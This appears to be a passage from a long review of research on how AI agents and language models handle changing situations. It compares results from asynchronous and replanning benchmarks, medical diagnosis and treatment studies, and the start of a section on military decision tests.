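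The 200 tasks come from five existing benchmarks and cover eight complications, such as late corrections, conflicting reports and subagents that fail. Each of nine agents attempted every task three times in each version.

| Agent | Success, batched | Success, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 34.7% |
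| GLM 5.3 Flash | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Average | 29.7% | 26.0% |

Luck could easily move one agent's score by three or four points, but all nine agents did worse. If each agent were equally likely to do better or worse, independently of the others, all nine would do worse only once in 512 times. However, the agents worked on the same tasks, so their results are not independent. The subagents also redid their work in each version, so the main agents did not receive exactly the same results.

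The batched scores predict the order of the agents almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The only agents that swap places are neighbours less than a point apart in the asynchronous version. But the average success rate is about an eighth lower in that version, so a buyer who relied on the batched scores would have chosen a good agent but expected too much of it. The success rates also don't measure how quickly agents finish, and finishing sooner is the usual reason for not waiting.

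In one failure on a scheduling task, Qwen 3.5 27B received a report while another subagent was still preparing a set of plans. The model gave its final answer, which shut down that subagent before the plans arrived. It could not make this mistake in the batched version, because it received everything before it had to answer.

Zeng and colleagues also scored how each agent responded to the most important message in a task. The agent had to meet up to four requirements: make the changes the message called for, keep work that was still valid, avoid prohibited actions and repeat any necessary checks. The average over these requirements counts for half the score and the final result for the other half. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of the three requirements that applied,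 and the proposal was satisfactory, so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 83.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average, at 45 out of 100. Prewritten scripts containing the correct responses scored between 96 and 99, so the low scores do not come from impossible requirements. Agents averaged only 9 when an old message arrived a second time, and 12 when a subagent failed. The right response to a repeated message is mostly to change nothing. Some of these scores are also low because an agent that finished before the message arrived received zero.

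One possible remedy is to tell the main agent to rebuild its plan after every new result. Doing so raised the scores of the three agents tested by only about three points and required 7.5% to 10% more calls to the model. The researchers did not check whether the agents followed the instruction, so it is unclear whether rebuilding the plan doesn't help much or the agents didn't do it.

### Sudden changes that break a plan

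A new message in Async-RBench may leave the plan intact, whereas in STT-Arena the original plan always fails. Hui and colleagues argue that earlier tests, including Gaia2 and Real-Time Reasoning Gym, mainly reward a timely response. They wanted to test whether an agent can abandon a plan and build another. In one of their examples, the agent has to get insulin to a clinic before a deadline. After the van has left, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours, so the agent has to recall the van, check the new hours and send a faster vehicle by a direct route.

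In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the 227 tasks. It completed 42% of the easy tasks and 24% of the hard ones. It also handled 52% of the impossible tasks correctly, by recognising that they could not succeed and telling the user. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that gave up too readily would also do well on impossible tasks.

Besides acting on outdated information, agents often misunderstood why something went wrong. One mistook a regulatory ban for a technical fault and tried to fix the wrong problem. Others adapted but never checked the result. For example, one agent moved resources to where they were needed but did not notice that they were not enough to meet the full demand.

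Hui and colleagues also gave four models versions of the tasks without the sudden changes. All four did better, and their ranking changed substantially. This seems to conflict with Async-RBench, where the ranking hardly changed. With only four models, chance could explain some of the difference. The two tests also make different demands, and the ability to replan may vary more between models than the ability to handle results one at a time.

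The drop alone does not prove that surprises make the models more error-prone, because a broken plan also makes the task longer. The original insulin plan has six steps, and recovery adds about eight more. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish six steps 74% of the time and fourteen steps 49% of the time, even if surprises did not raise its error rate. A fairer comparison would use an undisturbed task with as many steps as the disturbed one.

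Changes in STT-Arena happen when the agent reaches a certain point in the task, so thinking for longer does not make it late. Turning on reasoning substantially improved three of the four models compared and made almost no difference to the fourth. Reasoning therefore seems to help models replan when they have time for it.

### From reading a situation to acting on it

When an agent does the wrong thing, it may have misread the situation, or read it correctly and chosen badly. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to tell these errors apart. They took 19,663 snapshots from agents' tasks, such as simulated housework and customer service. For each snapshot, they asked a model to choose the next action from a list and, separately, to answer factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

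Most of the models in this study are built for speed. They choose from the list without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which does reason first, served as a reference. Its results were:

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| At least one fact wrong | 4.0% | 1.7% |

About 85% of GPT-6.1's wrong actions came when it had every fact right. This share was at least 73% for each of the six most accurate systems. Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly read correctly and then act wrongly.

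These shares can hide how much it matters whether the model reads the facts correctly. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly 10% of the time when it had all the facts right and 30% of the time when it did not. But it had all the facts right at 94% of the moments, so even if its reading had no effect on its actions, about 94% of its wrong actions would have followed a correct reading.

The researchers worked out the consequences of GPT-6.1's supposed errors in the three simulated worlds and found that between 34% and 96% of them, depending on the world, were as good as the action in the answer key. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to customers instead of making a change they had just confirmed. This counted as an error under the answer key, though some companies might prefer the extra caution.

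A second experiment gives stronger evidence that a model can read the facts correctly and still choose the wrong action. The researchers wrote 1,200 situations with a list of four rules and told the models to follow the first rule that applied. Four facts determined the right action. JEV, a fast commercial model, answered almost every question about those facts correctly. It chose the right action 100% of the time when it saw only a list of the facts, but 79% of the time when it had to extract them from a history of events. Its usual mistakes were to follow a later rule instead of the first that applied, or to act on a fact that was true but irrelevant.

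When the researchers added JEV's own answers about the facts to the history, its accuracy rose to 97%. GPT-6.1, which chose correctly 93% of the time from the history alone, did not benefit in the same way. Most of its errors came from misreading a fact, so its own summaries contained the same mistake.

JEV takes about 0.2 seconds per decision and GPT-6.1 about 2.3 seconds, so a designer might well prefer JEV when a situation changes quickly. Asking JEV for the facts first and then for an action would still take well under a second.

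The remedy helped much less on ordinary moments in agents' tasks, where even a list of correct facts raised JEV's accuracy by only four points. In simulated housework, giving it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to the sink, added 16 points. In Klein's model, a fire commander who recognises the type of fire also knows which goals are realistic. A fast model can apparently interpret a scene correctly without identifying which goals are realistic.

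### How errors add up over a long task

One wrong action does not have to ruin a task. Suppose each of n steps goes right with probability p, and the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors. If the steps are independent and any unrepaired error is fatal, the chance of finishing is

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))^n

As in the earlier example, an agent that takes 20 steps at 95% accuracy and can't repair its errors succeeds 36% of the time. If it repairs four errors in five, only 1% of steps go permanently wrong and it succeeds 82% of the time.

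| Errors repaired | Chance of completing 20 steps at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| Four in five | 82% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 95% |

A static question measures a model's accuracy on a single decision but gives it no chance to show how well it notices and corrects its mistakes. Two agents with the same accuracy on single decisions could therefore perform very differently on a long task.

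Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. Errors often cluster on particular tasks, which raises the overall success rate for a given average accuracy. An agent that never errs on half its tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the other half has an average accuracy of 95%. If it can't repair its errors, it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if every step independently had a 5% chance of error. Li and colleagues found such clustering in their frozen moments. All 14 of the more capable fast systems chose wrongly on the same 141 moments, although each had read the facts correctly.

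A changing situation can also lower an agent's chance of success, because repairs take time. If an agent repairs 80% of its errors in the first ten steps but only 40% in the last ten, when little time remains, its chance of success is 67%, compared with 82% if it repaired 80% throughout. An early mistake may also make later steps harder, as when a commander sends too few crews and then faces a larger fire.

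How serious an error is depends on the environment. In the simulated housework, between 86% and 90% of the fast systems' wrong actions added no more than one step to the shortest solution. In a cooking game, 6% of wrong actions after a correct reading made the task impossible to complete, compared with 20% after a misreading. Most of these errors could be repaired, but only if the agent noticed them. Zeng and colleagues labelled problems in a sample of 106 runs and found that unreliable checking was the most common. For example, one agent wrote a test that printed a failure message but did not register as a failure.

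### Laboratory tasks on which models did well

Models can also learn from feedback better than people do. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three standard psychological tasks to five models from 2024 and 2025 and to 360 people, 120 per task. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly take cards from four decks and have to discover that the two decks that pay more per card do worse in the long run. All five models beat the human participants, and four came close to the results of standard mathematical strategies.

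In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hides a coin. Three models did better than the human players, GPT-4o matched them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. People bet more as the odds improved, but DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet about 90% whether the odds were six to four or nine to one.

Large bets on the more likely colour earn more on average, so this inflexible habit produced the best scores. It would be dangerous where losses are hard to recover from. Someone who bets 90% of their money at even odds and loses has 10% left, and winning another 90% bet brings them back to only 19% of the original amount.

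The third task comes closest to a changing situation. Players sort cards by colour, shape or number according to a rule they aren't told, and they have to adapt when it changes. Most of the models outperformed people here too. The researchers had reworded the tasks and altered the payoffs to reduce the chance that the models were relying on memory.

These results are evidence that language models can learn from the consequences of their actions and adjust to a new rule. But the tasks pause for each decision and give clear, immediate feedback, which is also how Kahneman and Klein think people learn best. They have no delays like the delivery delays that misled players in the beer game. The human participants were also volunteers doing an unfamiliar task, not experts at work.

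### Whether the model, its software or the test is at fault

An agent's score depends on the model, the software that connects it to the world, and the test. Changing only the software can show how much of a failure is due to the model. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, September 2026) changed only the software, running several copies of the same model at once and letting each see what the others were writing. In the video game Doom, one copy planned in the background while another turned the latest plan into moves, frame by frame. This agent reacted much faster than one that had to finish reasoning before each move, and it kept the benefit of reasoning. The model had no special training for this.

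They also tested the design on 34 monitoring tasks, in which an agent reads a computer system's logs as they appear and looks for faults such as memory leaks. The results for the larger of their two models were:

| Agent | Faults identified correctly | Average share of the log seen before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log, then answers | 21 of 34 | 100% |
| Reads and thinks in turn, may answer early | 16 of 34 | 59% |
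| Reads and thinks at the same time | 19 of 34 | 55% |

The asynchronous agent answered after seeing about half the log. It gave two fewer correct answers than the agent that waited and three more than the agent that alternated between reading and thinking. With only 34 tasks, these differences could easily be chance, but the gain in speed is large. Some of the delay that seems to come from the model therefore comes from the software, which designers can improve without waiting for a better model.

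Instructions also affect how well an agent performs. At first, the model spent so long on irrelevant problems that it fell behind the incoming logs, and its accuracy was below 10%. The researchers then added a paragraph telling it to consider only problems with resource use and to keep its reasoning short. A tester who had stopped before this change would have concluded that the model could not monitor a system.

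Training can change the result too. Hui and colleagues trained a small model on tasks like those in STT-Arena, using example solutions they had edited to remove errors (blind retries and missing checks). Its score rose from 11% to 27%, about the same as that of GLM-5.1, one of the leading open models they tested. This suggests that models fail partly because they have had little practice with plans that stop working. But the same automated process produced both the training tasks and the test, so the small model may also have learned the kinds of change that process tends to produce. Testing it on new changes written by other people would show how much of the improvement carries over.

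## Medical evidence: from exam questions to patients whose condition unfolds

Researchers have tested AI models on medical exams, on simulated patients and in working clinics. If exam scores overstate how well models handle patients, results should get worse as the tests become more realistic. They do in several studies, but newer AI systems have also beaten physicians in tests where the test-taker has to decide what information to gather.

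Language models' scores on medical exams rose quickly. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) gathered 28 results on China's medical licensing exam from eight studies published between 2023 and 2025. GPT-3.5 scored between 36.5% and 54.7%, below the 60% needed to pass. Models from 2024 and 2025 generally did far better, with several results above 90%. Slightly fewer patients die under doctors with higher exam scores, but those doctors, unlike the models, have also spent years on wards.

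### From single questions to whole cases

Cha and colleagues examined what such scores mean for a whole patient, using 189 cases from the 2017 to 2021 exams. Each case describes one patient, followed by two to four questions, such as what the diagnosis is and then how to treat the patient. A model passed a case only if it answered every question correctly.

| Model | Questions correct | Cases fully correct | Expected if errors fell at random |
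|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

GPT-4o got about one question in six wrong but failed more than one case in three. Multiplication explains almost all of this. A model that answers 83.5% of questions correctly should get both parts of a two-question case right 0.835² = 70% of the time, all parts of a three-question case 58% of the time and all parts of a four-question case 49% of the time. The set has 101, 81 and 7 cases of these lengths, so the expected share is

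(101 × 0.70 + 81 × 0.58 + 7 × 0.49) ÷ 189 ≈ 64%

The table's last column comes from a similar calculation with a separate accuracy for each case length. The real results are about the same as the calculated ones or slightly better, so there is no sign in the study that whole cases are harder for models than the separate questions in them.

The design could hardly have shown such a problem, because each question went to the model in a new conversation and a wrong diagnosis did not carry over to the treatment question. On a ward, a doctor who makes the wrong diagnosis usually goes on to treat the wrong disease. A physician who read the cases found that 82.5% contained a later question that depended on an earlier one.

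Models with nearly the same accuracy per question can differ more in how many cases they get entirely right. DeepSeek-R1 answered one more question correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but passed seven more cases, because its 48 errors fell in 38 cases while Qwen's 49 errors fell in 45. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. But when a treatment needs several correct decisions, accuracy per question overstates how well a model performs, so someone who cares about patients should count cases.

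### Requesting the evidence

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on cases where they had to request evidence that an exam question would supply. The test used the hospital records of 2,400 real patients in Boston who came in with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). A model first read the patient's account of the illness. It could then request a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans, and it received the results the hospital had recorded. Once it stopped requesting information, it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

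The researchers also ran a version in which the models received all the relevant evidence at once, so the difference in results shows how much worse the models did when they had to gather evidence themselves.

| Model | All evidence supplied | Model requests evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |

All three models lost between 11 and 13 points, partly because they often skipped steps that medical guidelines require. In more than a third of cases, for example, WizardLM never asked for a physical examination.

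These results are dated. The models were all versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, because the rules on the data barred the researchers from sending it to OpenAI or Google. But related models had matched ChatGPT on medical exams, so the study did show that models could score respectably on exams and still do poorly on real cases. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, an account of the study by one of its authors, reports that four doctors who saw all the evidence for 80 of the patients got 89% right on average, while the best model got 73%.

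The models' accuracy also depended on things that should not matter. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 percentage points higher when it saw only the patient's account and the laboratory results than when it saw all the evidence. Rearranging the same evidence changed its accuracy on that disease by up to 18 points. The best order differed between diseases, so a doctor would have had to suspect the diagnosis already to arrange the evidence well. WizardLM's accuracy on gallbladder inflammation fell by 10.6 points when the instructions asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis".

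Some failures were more basic. Given a test result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat classified low results as low only 26.5% of the time.

The patients in Hager and colleagues' benchmark do not change, although the researchers describe it as realistic and it is closer to hospital practice than an exam is. If a laboratory test had been repeated, they kept only the first result, which they acknowledge leaves out any deterioration during the hospital stay. A model could request tests in any order and at any speed without affecting the patient. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model looks for evidence, which is only part of a dynamic decision task.

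### Newer models on hospital records

Several of the same researchers built a larger test from the same hospital's records, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-Note-Extract*). Agents had to make more specific requests than before, asking for an abdominal examination or a particular blood test instead of receiving the whole set of findings. The larger models diagnosed 82% to 88% of cases correctly, and a very small one, Qwen3.5 2B, diagnosed 51%. Letting models reason first did not reliably help, raising one model's accuracy and lowering another's.

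The rise from 55% to more than 80% in two years is too large to be explained by the change of test alone, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The new test covers different diseases, and the researchers selected records that contained enough evidence for a diagnosis, such as an electrocardiogram for a suspected heart attack. The records also make the agent's task somewhat easier. Doctors write discharge summaries after the diagnosis is known, and Schwethelm and colleagues point out that these summaries may omit distracting observations and rival explanations.

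*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent, MIRA, with doctors on the same kind of records. MIRA works in a simulated hospital computer system, where it questions a simulated patient by chat, orders tests and scans, prescribes drugs and books operations. The patient is another AI model that answers only from the documented history. The doctors used the same system on the same 311 patients, each of whom had one of eight conditions.

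MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of the patients correctly. Four board-certified physicians averaged 78.1%, and a group of six that included four trainees averaged 71.1%. MIRA also ordered 53.5% of the operations and other procedures that the patients had actually received, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians.

MIRA's advantage may come partly from requesting more blood measurements. It requested 51% of those in each patient's record, while the board-certified physicians requested 28%. The physicians may have missed some evidence because the test system was unfamiliar. In a hospital, they can order a routine panel without thinking about each measurement. The physicians requested slightly more scans than MIRA did, so MIRA was not simply ordering everything.

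In a separate test, MIRA had to decide which patients needed to stay in hospital. It admitted all 38 who did, but also some who could have gone home: three of 22 with pneumonia and six of 20 with a blood clot in the lung. Unnecessary admissions are safe for the individual patient but might not be safe for a hospital that is running out of beds during an epidemic. A test that presents patients one by one cannot reveal that risk.

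### Difficult cases and the physicians' 20%

The largest reported advantage for AI comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study. It uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published to teach doctors about difficult diagnoses. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions or order tests before committing to one diagnosis. A second AI model has the full case and reveals only what the test-taker asks for. Each test ordered adds to an estimated bill.

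In early trials, the researchers found that replying "not available" to a request revealed that the test-taker was on the wrong track. They changed the program to invent a plausible result when the published case contains none. The tests built on hospital records still return no result for such requests, which may make those tests slightly easier.

OpenAI's o3 model by itself reached 78.6% accuracy at an average cost of $7,850 per patient. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to needless expense and one checks for mistakes. With o3, the system reached 79.9% at $2,396 per patient, or 85.5% when the researchers combined several panels and allowed them to spend more.

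The doctor who argues against the leading theory is there to keep the panel from fixating on it. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a test, for a total of $795.

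Twenty-one physicians with a median of 12 years' experience tried the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9% right. The best of them reached 41%. These scores are a poor estimate of how doctors perform at work, because all the physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They were also not allowed to use search engines or other outside sources, partly because the answers were online. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not penalise a system for diagnosing rare diseases in people who do not have them.

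Setting the three comparisons side by side shows how much depends on the cases and the working conditions:

| Test | Evidence | Physicians | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues, common abdominal conditions | All supplied | 89% | 73% (best model) |
| Ferber and colleagues, eight hospital conditions | On request | 78% | 88% |
| Nori and colleagues, difficult teaching cases | On request | 20% | 86% (best system, all 304 cases) |

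The physicians' results vary far more than the AI systems' do, so a claim such as "four times as accurate as doctors" depends as much on the choice of cases as on the AI. The comparison on hospital records is more informative about everyday care, and the agent's lead there was about ten points.

These studies are still strong evidence against a common objection to exam scores, that models can answer only when someone else has gathered the facts. By 2025 and 2026, the best systems could gather facts well. In all of these studies, however, the patient's condition did not change while the system gathered them.

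### Treatment decisions without one right answer

A discharge summary can settle what a patient had, but many treatment decisions have no comparable answer key. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases on which hospital doctors are known to differ. They gave each case to six models five times in March and April 2025.

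| Decision | How the six models split |
|---|---|
| Give blood to a heart patient just below the usual threshold, or wait | 4 to 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner two days after a bleeding ulcer, or hold off | 3 to 3 |
| Send home a pneumonia patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly, or wait | 3 to 3 |
| Give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure, or not | 1 to 5 |

Each model's position here is the answer it gave most often across its five answers to a case. In the worst cases a model split three to two, the most inconsistent that five yes-or-no answers can be. Of all 120 answers, 102 (85%) matched the model's majority answer for that case. Tossing a coin for each answer would average 69% on this measure, so the models were well above chance but far from dependable.

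An exam would count half of the models wrong on the blood-thinner question, but doctors disagree on it too. The inconsistency between runs is more troubling, because a patient's treatment could depend on which run the doctor saw. None of the models' answers indicated that the case was uncertain. A benchmark that runs each question once and includes only questions with an accepted answer would not detect either problem.

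The yes-or-no format also makes the disagreement look larger than it would be on a ward. GPT-4o recommended waiting, repeating the blood test the next day, and transfusing if the level kept falling. GPT-o1 recommended giving one unit of blood and then retesting. Both plans use the next result to correct the first decision, so they might lead to similar treatment after a day or two. A single answer cannot show whether a model would make that correction.

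*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. The study compared AMIE, a Google medical system that uses the company's Gemini models, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated patients, each seen over three visits. Actors played the patients by text chat and, at later visits, reported new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. Three specialists rated each plan without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written it.

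| Share of plans | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall: AMIE | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Appropriate overall: physicians | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Treatment precise enough: AMIE | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Treatment precise enough: physicians | 62% | 65% | 67% |

AMIE's plans did not get worse as the cases developed, which is evidence against the idea that AI systems can give a good first answer but handle new information poorly. The physicians trailed AMIE by 23 points at the first visit and by 17 at the last.

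Several features of the study favoured AMIE. The researchers designed the scenarios around published British guidelines, which the physicians could also consult but AMIE could search quickly and at length. The physicians had to type their consultations, which doctors seldom do in practice. A plan that names the drug, dose and duration will also look better to a rater than a brief note from a doctor who knows the same things, though a patient or pharmacist does need those details.

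The bigger difference between this test and treating a deteriorating patient is time. Each scenario was prepared in advance, so the patient's condition did not respond to the dose that AMIE or the physician chose, and a mistaken plan at the first visit could not make the patient sicker by the second. The conversation paused until each reply, and nobody had to act before laboratory results came back. AMIE's results are therefore evidence that it can revise a plan, but they do not show how it would cope with a patient who gets worse during the consultation.

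### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

In a working clinic, patients do get better or worse, and a clinician usually makes the final decision. The largest early test in such a setting took place at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda developed the AI tool with OpenAI, and Ferber and colleagues describe it as a safety net that offers suggestions but does not act by itself.

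*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes during the visit and interrupted only when it detected a likely problem, while others worked without it. Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

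These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained. The study found no statistically significant difference in whether patients later said they felt better, though most primary care patients recover anyway, which makes a difference hard to detect. Because the reviewers worked from the visit records, a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

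Even so, this is the only one of these tests in which an AI model influenced the care of real patients, and errors fell. The model, GPT-4o, was the weakest of the four on the Chinese exam cases. A model that is unreliable on its own can still help a clinician who can reject its advice, provided the two make different errors. The researchers also stress that they had to fit the tool to the clinics' routine and actively encourage clinicians to use it. An exam score would not predict whether those efforts succeeded.

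### Chatbots and members of the public

People using a model can also perform much worse than the model does alone. Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain for their 2025 paper *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever source they normally would.

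| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the necessary knowledge, but their users' answers did not reflect it. Users often left out important details, and they did not always pick the right condition when a model mentioned several possibilities.

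Success rates multiply across stages, as they do across the questions in a case. Suppose a model recognises the condition 95% of the time from a full description, users give an adequate description 70% of the time, and they pick out the right suggestion half the time. Only the first figure comes from the study. The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 33%. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would add less than two percentage points. Teaching it to ask for missing details, or to state one clear recommendation, could add far more.

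Bean and colleagues also found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations in which another AI model played the patient predicted how people fared with the models. The finding about simulated patients is a reason for caution about MIRA's results, because MIRA questioned a simulated patient whose answers matched the documented history more than 99% of the time, whereas real patients forget things and misunderstand questions.

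AMIE did well with patients played by actors who had learned their cases, and it is a specialised medical system that leads the consultation. In the British study, by contrast, users had to decide what to tell a general-purpose chatbot. The three chatbots tested date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Only a new experiment with ordinary users would show how much of the gap remains.

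### Nurses and predictions that mislead

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods tested whether people with nursing training catch an AI system's mistakes. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge from the records of ten past patients whether each was heading for an emergency. Participants worked both without AI support and with it, in the form of predictions, explanations of what the algorithm had reacted to, or both.

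The researchers chose cases on which the algorithm ranged from very accurate to badly wrong. When it was most accurate, it improved participants' judgments by about 50% to 60%. When it was most misleading, their performance fell by more than 100% compared with working alone. This happened even though the patient data in front of them contradicted the prediction, and the explanations did not prevent the decline.

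An average over typical patients could hide this pattern. As a rough illustration, suppose the algorithm produces a gain of 55% when it is right and a loss of 110% when it misleads. The average effect is then positive as long as it misleads in fewer than one case in three. If it misled in one case in twenty, the average gain would be about 47% (0.95 × 55 − 0.05 × 110), but nurses would be much worse at judging the patients it was wrong about. Those may be the unusual patients for whom a nurse's own attention matters most.

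The study provides less evidence about experienced staff, because only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed. Nurses like those who recognised infections in newborns before blood tests detected them might be harder to mislead. The participants judged records without being able to examine the patient, call a colleague or look again in ten minutes. Any of these could expose a false alarm or a missed emergency.

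The Kenyan result and the nurses' result are compatible. Penda's tool gave feedback after clinicians had begun to form and record their own view, whereas a prediction on the screen can shape a nurse's view from the start. The Kenyan study also measured the average over ordinary visits, while Morey and colleagues looked for the algorithm's worst cases. A hospital would want to know both the average and the worst-case results before buying a system, and it can't learn either from the algorithm's accuracy when it works alone.

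### Prompting a model to think like an expert

If experienced people decide well by recognising situations, a model might do better by following their method. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested this idea with instructions based on naturalistic decision making. The model was given 45 real descriptions of symptoms that people had posted online and had to say whether each person should go to an emergency department, see a doctor in the coming days, or wait for the problem to pass. Two physicians had agreed on the right answer for each case.

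The default prompt only requested a classification. A second prompt followed the recognition-primed decision model. It told the AI to consider whether the case matched a typical one and what people usually do in such a case, then to imagine doing that here and judge whether it would work. A third followed the data/frame theory and told the AI to form an interpretation, look for facts that did not fit, and consider alternatives. Ten OpenAI models answered each case ten times with each prompt, for 13,500 answers in all.

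| Correct answer | Cases | Default prompt | Recognition prompt | Data/frame prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| See a doctor | 30 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Wait at home | 13 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| All cases | 45 | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from cases in which the person could safely have stayed at home. The models usually told these people to see a doctor, but did so less often with either new prompt. These cases made up 13 of the 45, so a gain of 16.4 points on them adds 16.4 × 13 ÷ 45 = 4.7 points to the overall score, slightly more than the whole gain from the recognition prompt.

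The overall scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that told everyone to see a doctor would get 30 of the 45 cases right (66.7%). That equals the models' average with the data/frame prompt and is higher than their average with the default prompt. But the program would send both emergencies to the wrong place, which the models almost never did. As with the safety benchmark on which a program could do well by always answering "unsafe", a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a program makes the errors that matter.

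It is also unclear whether the psychological theory behind the new prompts made the difference. The default prompt did not ask for reasoning, while both new prompts made the model write an analysis before it answered. Kopka and Feufel reply that models that reason by default also improved, so extra reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. That is fair, but the new prompts also told the models to question their first answer, and any instruction to do so might have made them less cautious. A comparison with an equally long prompt that encouraged careful reasoning without using the theory would separate these possibilities.

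The benefit disappeared with the newest models in the study. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 57.8% with the default prompt and 56.4% with the recognition prompt. With reasoning, it scored 52.0% and 53.1%. Both versions almost never advised anyone to wait at home, whatever the prompt. OpenAI may have made GPT-5.2 more cautious about medical advice. If so, its lower score reflects a choice about which errors to avoid more than a loss of medical knowledge.

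A fire commander's method works because of experience, which a prompt does not add. These prompts may help a model use what it has already learned, as the panel of imaginary doctors helped o3 consider hand sanitiser, but they cannot supply knowledge of which cues matter on a particular ward. The experiment also does not test how the method handles change, because each person's symptoms stayed as they had written them. Testing this would require a case in which the chest pain returns an hour after the model has advised waiting.

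## Simulated emergencies, war games and strategy: AI models in command roles

A military commander faces an opponent who responds to each move. Researchers have tested AI models in such roles in two ways. Some give a model a written crisis with a list of options and record its choice. Others run a war game, in which the model chooses repeatedly and each choice changes the situation it faces next. These tests have practical relevance because the US military reportedly began evaluating five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI.

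### Choosing from a list

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a static test of this kind with the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three options. Swapping the countries involved produces 66,473 questions, about 166 per scenario, but they still cover only 400 situations.

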